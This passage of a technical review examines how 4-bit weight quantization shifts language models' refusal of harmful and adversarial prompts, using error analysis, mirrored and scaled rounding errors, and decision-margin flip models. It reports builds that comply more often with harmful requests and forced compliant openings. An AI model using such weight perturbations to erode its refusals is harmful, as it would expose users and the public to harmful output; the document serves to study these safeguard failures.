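In *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) point out that backward bounds of this kind depend on the number and size of the layers but not on the actual weights. Weight values affect the bound only through κ_φ, which depends on where φ is evaluated. For the activation function tanh at 5, κ_φ is about 0.0009. With ℓ = 2, the value that Beuzeville and colleagues used for tanh, ℓ/κ_φ is about 2,200, as if the sum had 2,200 more terms. Mary (2025), in a talk also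 titled *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, concluded from the 1/κ_φ term that inference is not backward stable. The output of tanh at 5 is still accurate to within 2u, but the curve is almost flat there, so it takes a large change in the input to explain even a tiny change in the output.

As with a single matrix product, the factor n shrinks to about √n if the rounding errors have mean zero. If the weights also behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, the bound no longer depends on the width. Without an activation term, the bound is then about 2.5u, or about 1% in BF16.

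Beuzeville and colleagues tested the bounds on two small networks that classify images of clothing with about 90% accuracy, comparing single precision with double precision. The worst-case bounds were far too high, while the bounds for weights with mean zero were much closer to the measured errors. One of the networks used convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights across the image. Its backward error was about a tenth of the other network's, but its forward error was about the same, so its condition number must have been about ten times higher.

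The theorem doesn't cover attention, normalization or a residual stream. Its ΔA also changes with the input, because the rounding errors do.

### A 4-bit model as an exact run of W + E

Weight-only quantization needs no such theorem. The program replaces W by W + E and then runs the network in 16-bit arithmetic, so E is a backward error by construction, and it is the same for every prompt. (It may not be the smallest change that explains any particular output.)

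The 16-bit arithmetic also adds some error, but Kaya found it to be minor. For each of two models, Kaya compared the real 4-bit build with an ordinary BF16 model whose weights were W + E. The first token of the reply matched on 100% of prompts for one model and 99.5% for the other, and the average −log p per token differed by less than 0.001.

In a typical weight matrix of these models, the backward error ‖E‖ was about 9% of ‖W‖, whereas rounding to BF16 changes a weight by at most 0.4%. Numerical analysts normally judge a backward error against the uncertainty in the data, but trained weights have no measurement error to compare it with. A practical substitute is to check whether other sets of weights at the same distance from W behave alike. If they do, the size of E is enough to predict behavior.

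Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already tried this for general performance in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* In models from the BLOOM and LLaMA families, they replaced the error from rounding weights and activations to 8 bits with artificial errors of the same size in each matrix. The artificial errors did about as much damage as real quantization in BLOOM, but much more in LLaMA.

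The artificial errors did similar damage whether they followed a bell curve, followed a uniform distribution or had a single magnitude with random signs, but their placement made a large difference. Errors proportional to the size of each number did the least damage in every model, while errors concentrated on the small numbers almost destroyed performance. Floating-point rounding produces the proportional pattern, but rounding to an integer grid does not. The size of the error alone therefore did not explain even general performance. Gong and colleagues did not try reversing the sign of the real rounding error, which is the most informative test for refusal.

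### The first-order prediction

Let f(W) be the rate of some behavior, such as the share of harmful prompts with which the model complies. Scale the rounding error by a factor a. For small errors,

f(W + aE) ≈ f(W) + a⟨∇f, E⟩, with ⟨∇f, E⟩ = Σ_ij (∂f/∂W_ij) E_ij.

Under greedy decoding, a model either complies with a single prompt or refuses it, so the outcome changes abruptly and has no useful gradient. Over hundreds of prompts at different distances from the boundary between compliance and refusal, the refusal rate can change gradually enough for the approximation to make sense.

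The formula implies that half the error should cause half the change in behavior, and that −E should cause the opposite change. To see what random errors should do, write the inner product as

⟨∇f, E⟩ = ‖∇f‖ ‖E‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the error. For random errors in a model with N weights, cos θ averages zero and is typically about 1/√N. Individual random errors should therefore move the rate up or down, with no change on average.

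A condition number assumes that the error points in the worst direction, along the gradient (cos θ = 1). Llama-3.2-3B has about 3.2 billion weights, so √N is about 57,000. To first order, an error in the worst direction is therefore about 57,000 times more harmful than a typical random error of the same length.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random changes to the weights with the most damaging changes they found of the same size, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Along random directions, the scores stayed the same for some distance and then collapsed. Along the most damaging direction, every score had collapsed by the smallest step they tested.

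The first-order formula leaves out a second-order term,

(a²/2)⟨E, HE⟩,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. This term is the same for E and −E, and for random errors it does not average to zero. It is negligible for small errors but can dominate for large ones. Comparing the effects of E and −E separates the two: half the difference is the part that reverses with the error, and half the sum is the part that does not.

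### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya ran this test for refusal in November 2026 on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit format used round-to-nearest. Kaya fixed the main tests in advance, although the record of this is in a private repository rather than a public registry.

The experiment had two settings. In the forced start, the model had to continue a reply that began compliantly, for each of 562 harmful requests. In the free start, the model wrote its reply from the beginning, for each of 400 adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request. Kaya had set these 400 aside while exploring the effect on 200 others. Both the original and the quantized model received each prompt, and a larger language model judged whether the replies did what the prompt asked.

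Kaya first used 8-bit builds as a null, to measure how often labels change when nothing important has. These builds assigned ordinary replies almost the same likelihood as the original did. But in the forced start, only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies matched the original's token for token, and the label flipped on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The flips largely canceled, leaving net shifts of +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points that could all be chance. A flip on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that quantization has damaged refusal. At 4 bits, labels flipped about twice as often, but the net shift is a better measure of damage than the flip rate.

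| 4-bit shift in compliance (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these shifts were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and they went in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often (24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0%). Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer adversarial prompts. Its responses changed from compliance to non-compliance on 54 prompts and the other way on 13.

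Human labels support the Qwen result. Kaya labeled 400 pairs of forced-start replies across the three models without seeing which build had produced each reply. For Qwen2.5-3B, among the pairs that the judge had split, the harmful reply came from the 4-bit build in 34 cases and from the original in 9. Weighted to represent all the prompts, the human labels give a shift of +19.4 points, three times the judge's figure. The interval is wide, from 6 to 33 points, because only 25 labeled pairs represent the 393 prompts on which the judge rated neither reply harmful.

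Human labels and the judge agreed on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model. For two of the models, agreement beyond chance fell below the threshold Kaya had set in advance. So the direction of Qwen's shift is fairly secure, but its size isn't. Llama's shift has no human labels, though a second automatic judge also found a drop (7.2 points).

In an exploratory comparison, Llama's 4-bit build also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of adversarial prompts, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. When Kaya supplied a compliant opening for the same 400 adversarial prompts, Llama's shift almost disappeared (−1.3 points), even though the rounding error was the same. Changing the setting changes f and its gradient in the first-order formula, so the same E can shift one behavior but not a closely related one.

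### Reversing, scaling and shuffling the error

For each of the two significant shifts, Kaya built models with altered versions of E. The mirror has weights W − E. One build uses half of E and another uses double. Three shuffled builds rearrange the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three Gaussian builds replace them with random noise. The shuffled and Gaussian errors have the same size as E in every row of every matrix. The likelihood loss below is the increase in average −log p per token on the original model's replies to harmless prompts.

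| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Likelihood loss | Llama-3.2-3B, free start | Likelihood loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W − E (mirror) | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| W + ½E | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| W + E (real 4-bit build) | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| W + 2E | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | 0.155 to 0.180 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | 0.066 to 0.069 |
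| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | 0.138 to 0.178 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | 0.061 to 0.067 |

The results follow the first-order prediction quite closely. The shift is almost proportional to the error, at +4.6 points per unit of E for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B, and the mirror error produces a shift of the opposite sign in both models. The six random errors produce average shifts of +0.4 and −1.1 points, respectively, both indistinguishable from zero.

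Neither mirror shift is significant alone, but both differ clearly from the real build's shifts. Half of that difference is the part of the shift that reverses when the error is reversed, which is +4.6 points for Qwen and −7.0 points for Llama. The remaining +1.6 and −3.3 points do not reverse, so the linear term accounts for roughly 70% of the real build's shift in each model.

Likelihood, by contrast, falls under both E and −E, and doubling the error makes the drop about six times as large, which looks more like a quadratic term than a linear one. This makes sense because the original model is close to the best possible predictor of its own replies, so a small change in any direction makes the prediction slightly worse, and the linear term nearly vanishes. Compliance with adversarial prompts is not at a maximum or minimum in this sense, so it has a linear term.

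This explains why a likelihood check can miss a change in refusal. At half the real error, Llama showed more than half of its full behavioral shift but only 13% of its full likelihood loss. Kaya thinks the loss of 0.005 is probably too small for a perplexity check to detect. The same argument would apply to any behavior rate that is not at a maximum or minimum, including many unrelated to safety, so it does not explain why refusal would change before other behaviors.

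### How specific the effect is

Kaya concluded that both shifts are specific to the rounding error. The mirror and the scaled builds are good evidence that the particular numbers in E set the direction of each shift, but they don't show that quantization is more dangerous to refusal than random noise of the same size.

An average near zero can hide large individual effects. Among Llama's random builds, one shifted by −7.3 points and another by +6.5, and each shift was individually distinguishable from zero. The standard deviation across the six builds was about 5 points, compared with roughly 2 expected from the limited number of prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation was about 2 points, hardly more than expected by chance.

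The real error had the largest effect of the seven in both models. But if a real rounding error were just one more random draw, it would still have the largest effect one time in seven. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where the real build had already shifted, which favors real errors with unusually large effects. The confidence intervals don't account for this, because they come from resampling prompts and treat the six random errors as fixed. Determining whether rounding has any special tendency to affect refusal would require many more draws, in settings chosen without looking at the 4-bit result.

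Some evidence suggests that Llama-3.2-3B leans toward refusal under quantization. Its shuffled builds, which keep each group's error values but change their positions, lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 points, about half the shift from the real rounding error. Two other formats also made it less compliant, GPTQ by 5.2 points and MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format with shared scales, by 16.0. Part of GPTQ's shift is unsurprising, since its error had a cosine of 0.32 with the round-to-nearest error in the typical matrix. MXFP4's cosine was only 0.07, so the linear term for the part of its error shared with round-to-nearest would account for less than a point of its shift.

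In Llama, neither the AWQ shift (+1.0 points) nor the Q4_K_M shift (+2.5) was significant. In Qwen2.5-3B, AWQ reproduced the shift toward harm (+4.8) but MXFP4 did not (−0.7), even though MXFP4 had a larger error than the default format and lost more likelihood. None of bits per weight, error size or likelihood correctly predicted the order of the shifts, and Kaya's measurements of the refusal direction did not reliably predict the shifts either. Each build has its own E, which also helps explain why audits of quantized models disagree.

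Kaya did not make a real prediction, which would require calculating ⟨∇f, E⟩ before running the quantized model. The experiment confirms the form of the first-order formula for models of 3 billion parameters under greedy decoding, but Kaya took the formula's one coefficient from the measured shifts.

### Random noise and the safety basin

Earlier studies of random noise seem to disagree with controls that average to zero. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added noise to the weights of four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing until the noise reached a certain size, and then refusal collapsed abruptly. They call the range of noise over which the models keep refusing a "safety basin". They scaled the noise to the weights of each layer and found that the models broke completely once it exceeded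 0.5 times the norm of the weights. On that scale, Kaya's 4-bit errors are about 0.09.

Noise in the activations can also weaken refusal, as Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz reported in *Noise injection systemically degrades large language model safety guardrails* (2025). The researchers did not match the noise to the size of a quantizer's error in either case.

The starting compliance rate explains much of the apparent conflict. The four original models failed to refuse at most 2.5% of the 520 requests in the benchmark that Peng and colleagues used. When a model refuses nearly everything, almost every possible flip is toward compliance, so noise large enough to cause many flips must lower the refusal rate. Kaya's two shifts started from compliance rates of 18% and 45%, which left plenty of room to move in either direction. The size of the noise also matters, because the second-order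 term grows with a² and has the same sign for E and −E.

Peng and colleagues also saw the reverse case with adversarial prompts that attackers had developed against specific models. Four of six such prompts for Llama 2 worked on the original weights, but some small changes to the weights made those four much less successful. An attack tuned to one set of weights is near its most effective on those weights, so random changes to them mostly weaken it.

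A flat basin is therefore compatible with shifts of several points at 4 bits. Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that, for Qwen2.5-7B, more than 90% of random directions leave refusal of plain harmful requests unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. That is probably more noise than 4-bit rounding adds, since weights in models of this size typically have magnitudes of a few hundredths. But plain requests are the easy case, and the shifts were also small in Kaya's forced-start test when no compliant opening was supplied, at +2.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B, −2.0 for Llama-3.2-3B and +0.2 for Qwen3-4B.

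The noise studies give little support to the idea that refusal breaks first. Peng and colleagues found that scores on three knowledge tests declined gradually with distance from the original model, while refusal stayed flat. Chen and colleagues found flat regions for capabilities too. In their Llama and Qwen models, the flat region for refusal was as wide as the one for general knowledge and wider than the one for coding. It was clearly narrower than the one for general knowledge only in Mistral. Both groups found that larger models have wider flat regions, so shifts measured in 3-billion-parameter models may overstate the shifts in larger ones.

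## Decision margins and how a small error changes an answer

A refusal rate can drift by a few points, but a single greedy choice stays the same until the top two logits tie. The condition numbers used so far don't measure how fragile that choice is, because they would be zero for every prompt with a single top token, even one where a small error would change the choice.

Numerical analysts call a problem ill-posed if an arbitrarily small change in its data can make the answer jump, and they measure how far a given problem is from the nearest ill-posed one. James Demmel showed in 1987 that for several standard problems, such as inverting a matrix, the condition number is roughly the reciprocal of this distance. In a choice between tokens, the ill-posed cases are ties, so the choice becomes more sensitive to small errors as the preferred token's lead shrinks.

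### The distance to a tie

Suppose the logit of a token that begins a refusal is 10.2, and the logit of a token that begins an answer is 10.0. The margin m is 0.2. A difference of logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so the refusal token is e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as likely as the other. By the componentwise formula, the condition number of the difference is

(10.2 + 10.0) / 0.2 = 101.

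Suppose a model's logit for refusing is 10.2 and its logit for answering is 10, a margin of 0.2. A 1% error in each logit can erase that margin. If the refusal logit falls to 10.098 and the answer logit rises to 10.1, the model starts to answer. If both rise by 1%, the margin grows to 0.202 and the model still refuses.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the condition number, which would fall from 101 to 1 if the two logits were shifted to 0.2 and 0. It is safer to compare the margin with the absolute error in the difference between the logits, because an error of more than 0.2 against the preferred token flips the decision in either case.

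The same idea works for errors in the weights. If ∇m is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights W, the nearest tie is, to first order, at a distance of |m|/‖∇m‖. Dividing by ‖W‖ gives the reciprocal of the margin's normwise condition number, as in Demmel's result. That is the distance in the worst direction, though, and a random error usually has to be much longer to reach a tie. For a particular rounding error E, the new margin is about

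m' = m + ⟨∇m, E⟩.

The error E is the same for every prompt, but the margin m and its gradient ∇m vary, so the same build can change the answer to one prompt and not another. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (Xiao and Cao, 2026) illustrates this for programs that decide which of two stored items is closer to a query. An error that doesn't change the decision when one item is clearly closer could reverse it when the two are almost equally close.

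Some decisions have no margin because BF16 can round two different logits to the same number. When the top two logits tie, even the unquantized model's choice is arbitrary. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found exact ties for first place at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%.

### A Gaussian model of flips

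To predict how often decisions flip, the simplest assumption is that quantization adds an error ε to every margin, and that these errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A decision flips when the error is larger than the margin and points against the preferred option, so

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Margin, in units of σ | Share of decisions that flip |
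| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

A particular build is deterministic under greedy decoding, so the formula describes the share of decisions with a given margin that flip, not the chance that one prompt's answer flips on a rerun.

Xu and colleagues apply this model to refusal, which they treat as a linear classifier, w·h − θ > 0, on the activations h, with Gaussian noise added to h. A refusal then has less than a 5% chance of flipping if its margin is more than 1.65 times the standard deviation of the noise along w. This argument is theoretical, and how many refusals have margins that large has to be measured.

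The formula fits well for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) compared about 100,000 token choices in each of two models, LLaDA and Dream, before and after rounding weights and activations to 4 bits. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% flipped in LLaDA and 51% in Dream, close to the expected 50%. With σ fitted to the observed flips, the curve missed the flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points in LLaDA and 0.8 in Dream. Fitting σ this way makes a good match easier, however, and predicting flip rates would require estimating σ independently.

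### Reward models

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, ran that harder test on reward models, which score replies and which developers use to train chat models or to pick the best of several replies. The decision is which of two replies gets the higher score, and the margin is the difference between the scores. They compared BF16 models with four kinds of 4-bit build on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one reply is known to be better. These are some of their results:

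| Reward model | 4-bit method | Change in accuracy (points) | Decisions flipped | Became wrong : became right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Round-to-nearest | −4.96 | 12.33% | 258 : 110 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | NF4 | −2.08 | 6.83% | 133 : 71 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | −0.03 | 3.99% | 60 : 59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Round-to-nearest | −0.34 | 3.02% | 50 : 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | NF4 | −0.20 | 1.21% | 21 : 15 |

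In the Llama-3.2-1B build, 119 decisions changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.03 points because the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right almost canceled. Someone who checked only accuracy would conclude that the two models were the same.

Shewale and colleagues measured σ on half the pairs and predicted flips on the other half. The formula located the flips well, with 89% to 100% of them, depending on the build, occurring in pairs with margins below 2σ. But it predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer. For the Llama build above, it predicted that 7.3% of the held-out pairs would flip, and 3.8% did. The researchers do not explain the excess. One possible cause is that errors are larger for pairs with wide margins, which would raise σ without causing flips.

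Larger reward models flipped fewer decisions because fewer of their margins were small enough for the error to reverse. Under NF4, the share of decisions with a margin below 2σ fell from 24.9% in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 7.0% in the 8-billion-parameter one, while σ fell from 0.34 to 0.10 of the spread of the model's margins. The damage correlated more strongly with the share of decisions below 2σ (0.96) than with σ alone (0.78), so the size of an error should be judged against the margins it acts on.

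The formula was less accurate for generative judges, which are ordinary chat models that read two replies and write "A" or "B". Their margin is the difference between the logits of the two letters. For Qwen2.5-3B with round-to-nearest, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. It also predicted too few flips in one other case out of six. Judges flipped decisions with margins of 3σ to 5σ, though Gaussian errors are almost never that large. This failure matters for refusal because a chat model's choice between two tokens resembles a refusal decision much more than a reward model's score does.

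The Gaussian assumption was unnecessary even for reward models. In pairs of one flipped and one unflipped comparison from the same RewardBench test, the flipped one had the smaller margin 92.7% of the time, and ranking comparisons by margin requires neither σ nor a Gaussian. Counting flips on 200 problems and assuming the rate would hold predicted the overall flip rate on similar data with an average error of 0.99 points, compared with 2.35 for the Gaussian formula.

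The formula was more useful when the data changed. Shewale and colleagues built a set of mathematics problems with deliberately persuasive wrong answers, where margins were generally wider. With σ from RewardBench, the formula predicted the flip rate on these problems with an error of 0.59 points. Assuming the same flip rate as on RewardBench gave an error of 3.40 points. A logistic curve in |m| did about as well as the Gaussian, so the advantage came from using the margins.

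No version of this model predicts which direction of change will be more common. On the adversarial problems, round-to-nearest changed 146 comparisons from right to wrong across four Skywork reward models, and only 54 from wrong to right. NF4 also changed more comparisons from right to wrong than the reverse in that family (73 to 35), but fewer in a second family, GRM (13 to 41). The direction depended on the combination of model and quantizer, as it did with Kaya's opposite shifts in refusal.

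The size of the margins also depends on the task. When the two versions of the Llama-3.2-1B reward model picked the best of 64 solutions for each of 1,000 mathematics problems, their choices differed on 50.3% of problems, or 34.5% excluding ties for the top score. That is many times the 3.99% of benchmark pairs that flipped, presumably because the best two of 64 candidates tend to have very similar scores. Most of the different choices did not change the final answer, which differed on only 4.5% of problems.

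### From margins to a flip rate

The Gaussian formula gives a probability for one margin. For a whole set of decisions, a simpler formula needs only the number of decisions close to a tie. Felicio derives it as

flip rate ≈ ½ ρ(0) E|Δm|.

Here ρ(0) is the density of margins just above zero (the share of decisions per unit of margin), and E|Δm| is the average amount by which quantization changes a margin.

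Suppose 10% of decisions have a margin below 0.5, spread evenly over that range, so the density is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Suppose also that quantization moves every margin by 0.3, half the time toward a tie and half the time away from it. Decisions with margins below 0.3 make up 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the total. Only the half that move toward a tie flip, so the flip rate is 3%.

Averaging the Gaussian curve over evenly spread margins gives the same result, but the formula also holds for errors that aren't Gaussian. It requires that the errors are small compared with the range over which the density is roughly constant, and that they push margins down as often as up. Felicio checked the second condition on 372 compressed models and found that the median share of downward displacements at fragile positions was 50.4%.

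The 3% is churn, the share of decisions that flip in either direction. Suppose the decisions are refusals and compliances, with equally many of each close to the tie. If errors are as likely to favor refusal as compliance, 1.5% of decisions flip each way and the refusal rate stays the same. If every displacement of 0.3 instead favors refusal, 3% of decisions still flip, but all of them become refusals, and the refusal rate rises by 3 percentage points.

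### Why flips track total variation

Developers rarely publish margins. They more often report how far the quantized model's probabilities q have moved from the original probabilities p, usually as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Total variation (TV) is another such measure:

KL = Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i)

TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

TV is simply the total probability that moves from some tokens to others. The two measures respond differently to a small error. Here is what happens to a choice between two equally likely tokens when quantization moves the difference between their logits:

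| Displacement of the margin | TV | KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.4 | 0.099 | 0.020 |

Doubling a small displacement of the logits doubles the total variation distance (TV) between the original and changed distributions but quadruples the KL divergence. KL is at its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are equal, so it has no first-order term there. For a small change Δz in the logits, KL is about ½ Var_p(Δz), where the variance is weighted by the original probabilities p. The flip rate is proportional to the displacement, so it grows as the square root of KL.

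TV is proportional to the flip rate, and a simple case shows why the ratio is close to one. With two options, a small displacement Δm moves a probability of p(1 − p)|Δm|, where p is the probability of the preferred option. If the margins are spread evenly with density ρ over the first few units, the average TV is

ρ|Δm| ∫ p(1 − p) dm = ρ|Δm| (1 − ½) = ½ρ|Δm|,

because p(1 − p) is the rate at which p rises with the margin, and p rises from ½ at a tie to 1. This is exactly the flip rate from the density formula.

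Felicio tested both relationships on 802 compressed or perturbed versions of 19 open models, using nine methods that included rounding, pruning, KV-cache quantization and Gaussian noise in the weights. Felicio gave each altered model and its original the same text and compared their most likely next token at every position, so the results don't include any growth of the error over a generated reply. The median ratio of flips to TV was 1.05, and 95% of the versions had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29.

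For a fixed model and text, the share of token choices that flipped grew roughly as the square root of KL. But the factor multiplying the square root varied from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts, so a KL of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of token choices had flipped. When two compressed models came from different reports, the one with the lower KL had more flips in 11% of cases, while the one with the lower TV had more flips in 1%.

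Felicio traces most of the variation between texts to averaging. Reports give KL averaged over tokens, and the square root is taken of that average. If every token has a KL of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1. If one token in sixteen has a KL of 0.16 and the rest have none, the average KL is still 0.01, but the average square root is only 0.025, so we would expect about a quarter as many flips. Mathematical text is more like the second case, because a few tokens account for most of the divergence.

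The square-root rule held up to a KL of about 0.25, which covers most 4-bit models made by plain rounding (the median was 0.108, but some reached 0.75). Above that, the rule increasingly underestimated the number of flips. At 2 bits, 94% to 100% of choices changed and no such rule could work. The results of two tests that Felicio registered in advance also mostly favored TV. The ratio held for all eight models on computer code and for 37 of 38 further builds running on real low-precision kernels, though it fell below one on code for two new models.

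Methods that moved the output probabilities by the same amount had similar effects on margins and flip rates. At a given KL, most methods displaced the margins about as much as Gaussian noise did, while layer removal and KV-cache quantization displaced them slightly less. For a given model and text, each of the nine methods had a typical flip rate within 5.5% of a shared curve. This is compatible with Kaya's result that the particular rounding error determines the direction of a shift in refusal, because Felicio's rule predicts the number of changed choices from the amount of probability moved but does not predict whether the changes favor refusal.

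### The same error on harder questions

How many margins fall near zero depends heavily on the questions. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and assigns a probability to each listed option. On questions like those in its training data, only 4% of its margins were below 1, and a 4-bit build changed 4.3% of decisions. On public benchmark questions, where the model was close to guessing, 59% of margins were below 1, and the same build changed 21.4% of decisions. Even BF16 changed 2.2% of decisions on the benchmark questions, compared with 0.2% on those resembling the training data.

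The ratio of flips to TV was 0.92 on familiar questions, near Felicio's figure, but 1.83 on the harder benchmark questions, where Khan and Tiwari had predicted that it would fall below 0.6. The two-option calculation explains why it could rise. If margins are densest near zero, the average TV is lower than ½ρ(0)|Δm|, because it also covers the wider margins, where there are fewer decisions. So a developer can't use TV measured on ordinary text to predict how many refusals will flip, and would at least have to measure it on harmful prompts.

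Close calls also explain why a few decisions change at 8 bits. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares 8-bit and BF16 versions of three models, of the same general kind as Laya, on 307,900 decisions. The two versions agreed on about 99% of them, and accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points. Agreement fell to about 97% on questions answered with a level on a scale, where neighboring levels often had similar probabilities. Merging the fine-tuned part of each model into its BF16 weights, which would change nothing in exact arithmetic, changed 0.45% to 0.68% of decisions, more than half as many as 8-bit quantization did.

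The largest test of this pattern on chat models concerns social bias. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 datasets. They measured uncertainty as entropy, scaled from 0 for certainty to 1 when all options are equally likely. Answers with an entropy above 0.66 flipped 10% to 20% of the time, while those below 0.33 flipped less than 2% of the time on most datasets. With two options, an entropy of 0.66 corresponds to probabilities of about 83% and 17%, a margin of 1.6. An entropy of 0.33 corresponds to about 94% and 6%, a margin of 2.75.

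Aggregate scores also hid these flips. On two multiple-choice datasets, 13% to 14% of answers flipped without a significant change in the bias score, as did 21% on a dataset of open-ended conversations. Bias rose by up to 18.6% for some social groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others, so the flips did not cancel out within every group.

Hua and colleagues also used preference tuning to make a model less certain before quantizing it, and more of its answers then flipped. This makes it less likely that uncertain answers flip only because their questions are unusual in some other way. Unlike Shewale and colleagues, they did not find that larger models were consistently more robust. Margins widen with size in reward models from one family trained with the same recipe, but this may not hold across chat models with different training.

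### Whether quantization shrinks margins

The Gaussian model assumes that errors average zero at every margin. Zekun Wu, Swati Dhiman and Adriano Koshiyama dispute this in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026). According to Khan and Tiwari's account of their work, they propose that

m' ≈ c·m + b,

with c usually below 1, and report that this line predicts the flip rates of 16 language models. Quantization would then mainly shrink margins in proportion to their size.

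Khan and Tiwari fitted the same line to Laya and got a different answer:

| Change to the model | Slope c | Offset b | Standard deviation of remaining error | Flips observed | Flips predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit weights | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 6-bit weights | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 4-bit weights | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| 3-bit weights | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% | 13.7% |
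| Top 8 of 28 layers removed | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 2.4% | 11.6% |

Rounding left the slope close to 1, but it lowered all the margins by a similar amount and added noise. Removing layers was the only change that shrank the margins drastically, to about a ninth of their size, and it flipped just 2.4% of decisions.

The last row shows that shrinkage alone is harmless, because multiplying every margin by the same positive number never changes which option is ahead. Shrinkage can do damage only by making a margin small enough for the remaining noise to reverse the decision. With noise of σ = 0.5, a decision with a margin of 1 flips 2.3% of the time, and either shrinking the margin by a fifth or subtracting 0.2 raises this to 5.5%. With a margin of 0.2, shrinking it by a fifth raises the flip probability only from 34% to 37%, but subtracting 0.2 raises it to 50%. An offset therefore does more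 damage than shrinkage to the closest decisions.

Other evidence supports shrinkage, at least for some methods. *HiFA4* (2026) looked at 4-bit attention and measured the gap between the top two logits on questions that the original and both quantized versions answered correctly. Direct quantization clearly narrowed the gaps. Shewale and colleagues also found shrinkage in their reward models, strongest under round-to-nearest. But adding a slope and an offset to their noise model improved its predictions of held-out flips in only 17 of 30 cases, about what they would expect by chance.

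Some of the apparent decline in margins may come from how researchers measure them. Khan and Tiwari compare the original winner with whichever rival is strongest after rounding. Random errors raise some rivals and lower others, but the comparison always uses the highest. So with several close rivals, noise alone lowers the average margin, and more noise lowers it further. The offsets in the table do grow with the noise, and the same effect may contribute to the narrower gaps in *HiFA4*.

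Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied language models, whereas Laya is a small encoder, so both results could be correct. Neither result would explain a change in the refusal rate, because these fits track the preferred option's lead, whichever option that is. A smaller lead makes both refusals and compliances less secure.

### Are refusal margins unusually small?

Premise 4 of the argument that refusal breaks first is that refusals have smaller margins than general capabilities, or lie in more sensitive directions. None of these studies establishes the claim about margins. Establishing it would require measuring the margins of refusals and ordinary answers in the same model, then dividing each margin by the displacement that the same build causes.

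The work closest to the question is *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*, a 2026 workshop paper by Muhammed Razan and Gademsetti Shivam. According to Kaya, they compared how random weight noise and real 4-bit error affect first-token margins. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model. The noise model predicted too few flips, as the Gaussian formula did for generative judges. This supports the margin account among refusals, but it does not show that refusals as a group have smaller margins than other answers.

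Some answers that resemble refusals have very large margins. When one of Hua and colleagues' datasets asked for decisions about people with a social stigma, the models chose "cannot answer" with near certainty, and fewer than 1% of responses flipped. The wide flat regions that Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found for plain harmful requests also suggest large margins. Adversarial prompts and forced openings probably have smaller margins, since Kaya saw many labels change there even at 8 bits. But people design such prompts to bring the model close to complying, so small margins there would result from the choice of prompts. A fair comparison would be with ordinary questions that are similarly difficult for the model.

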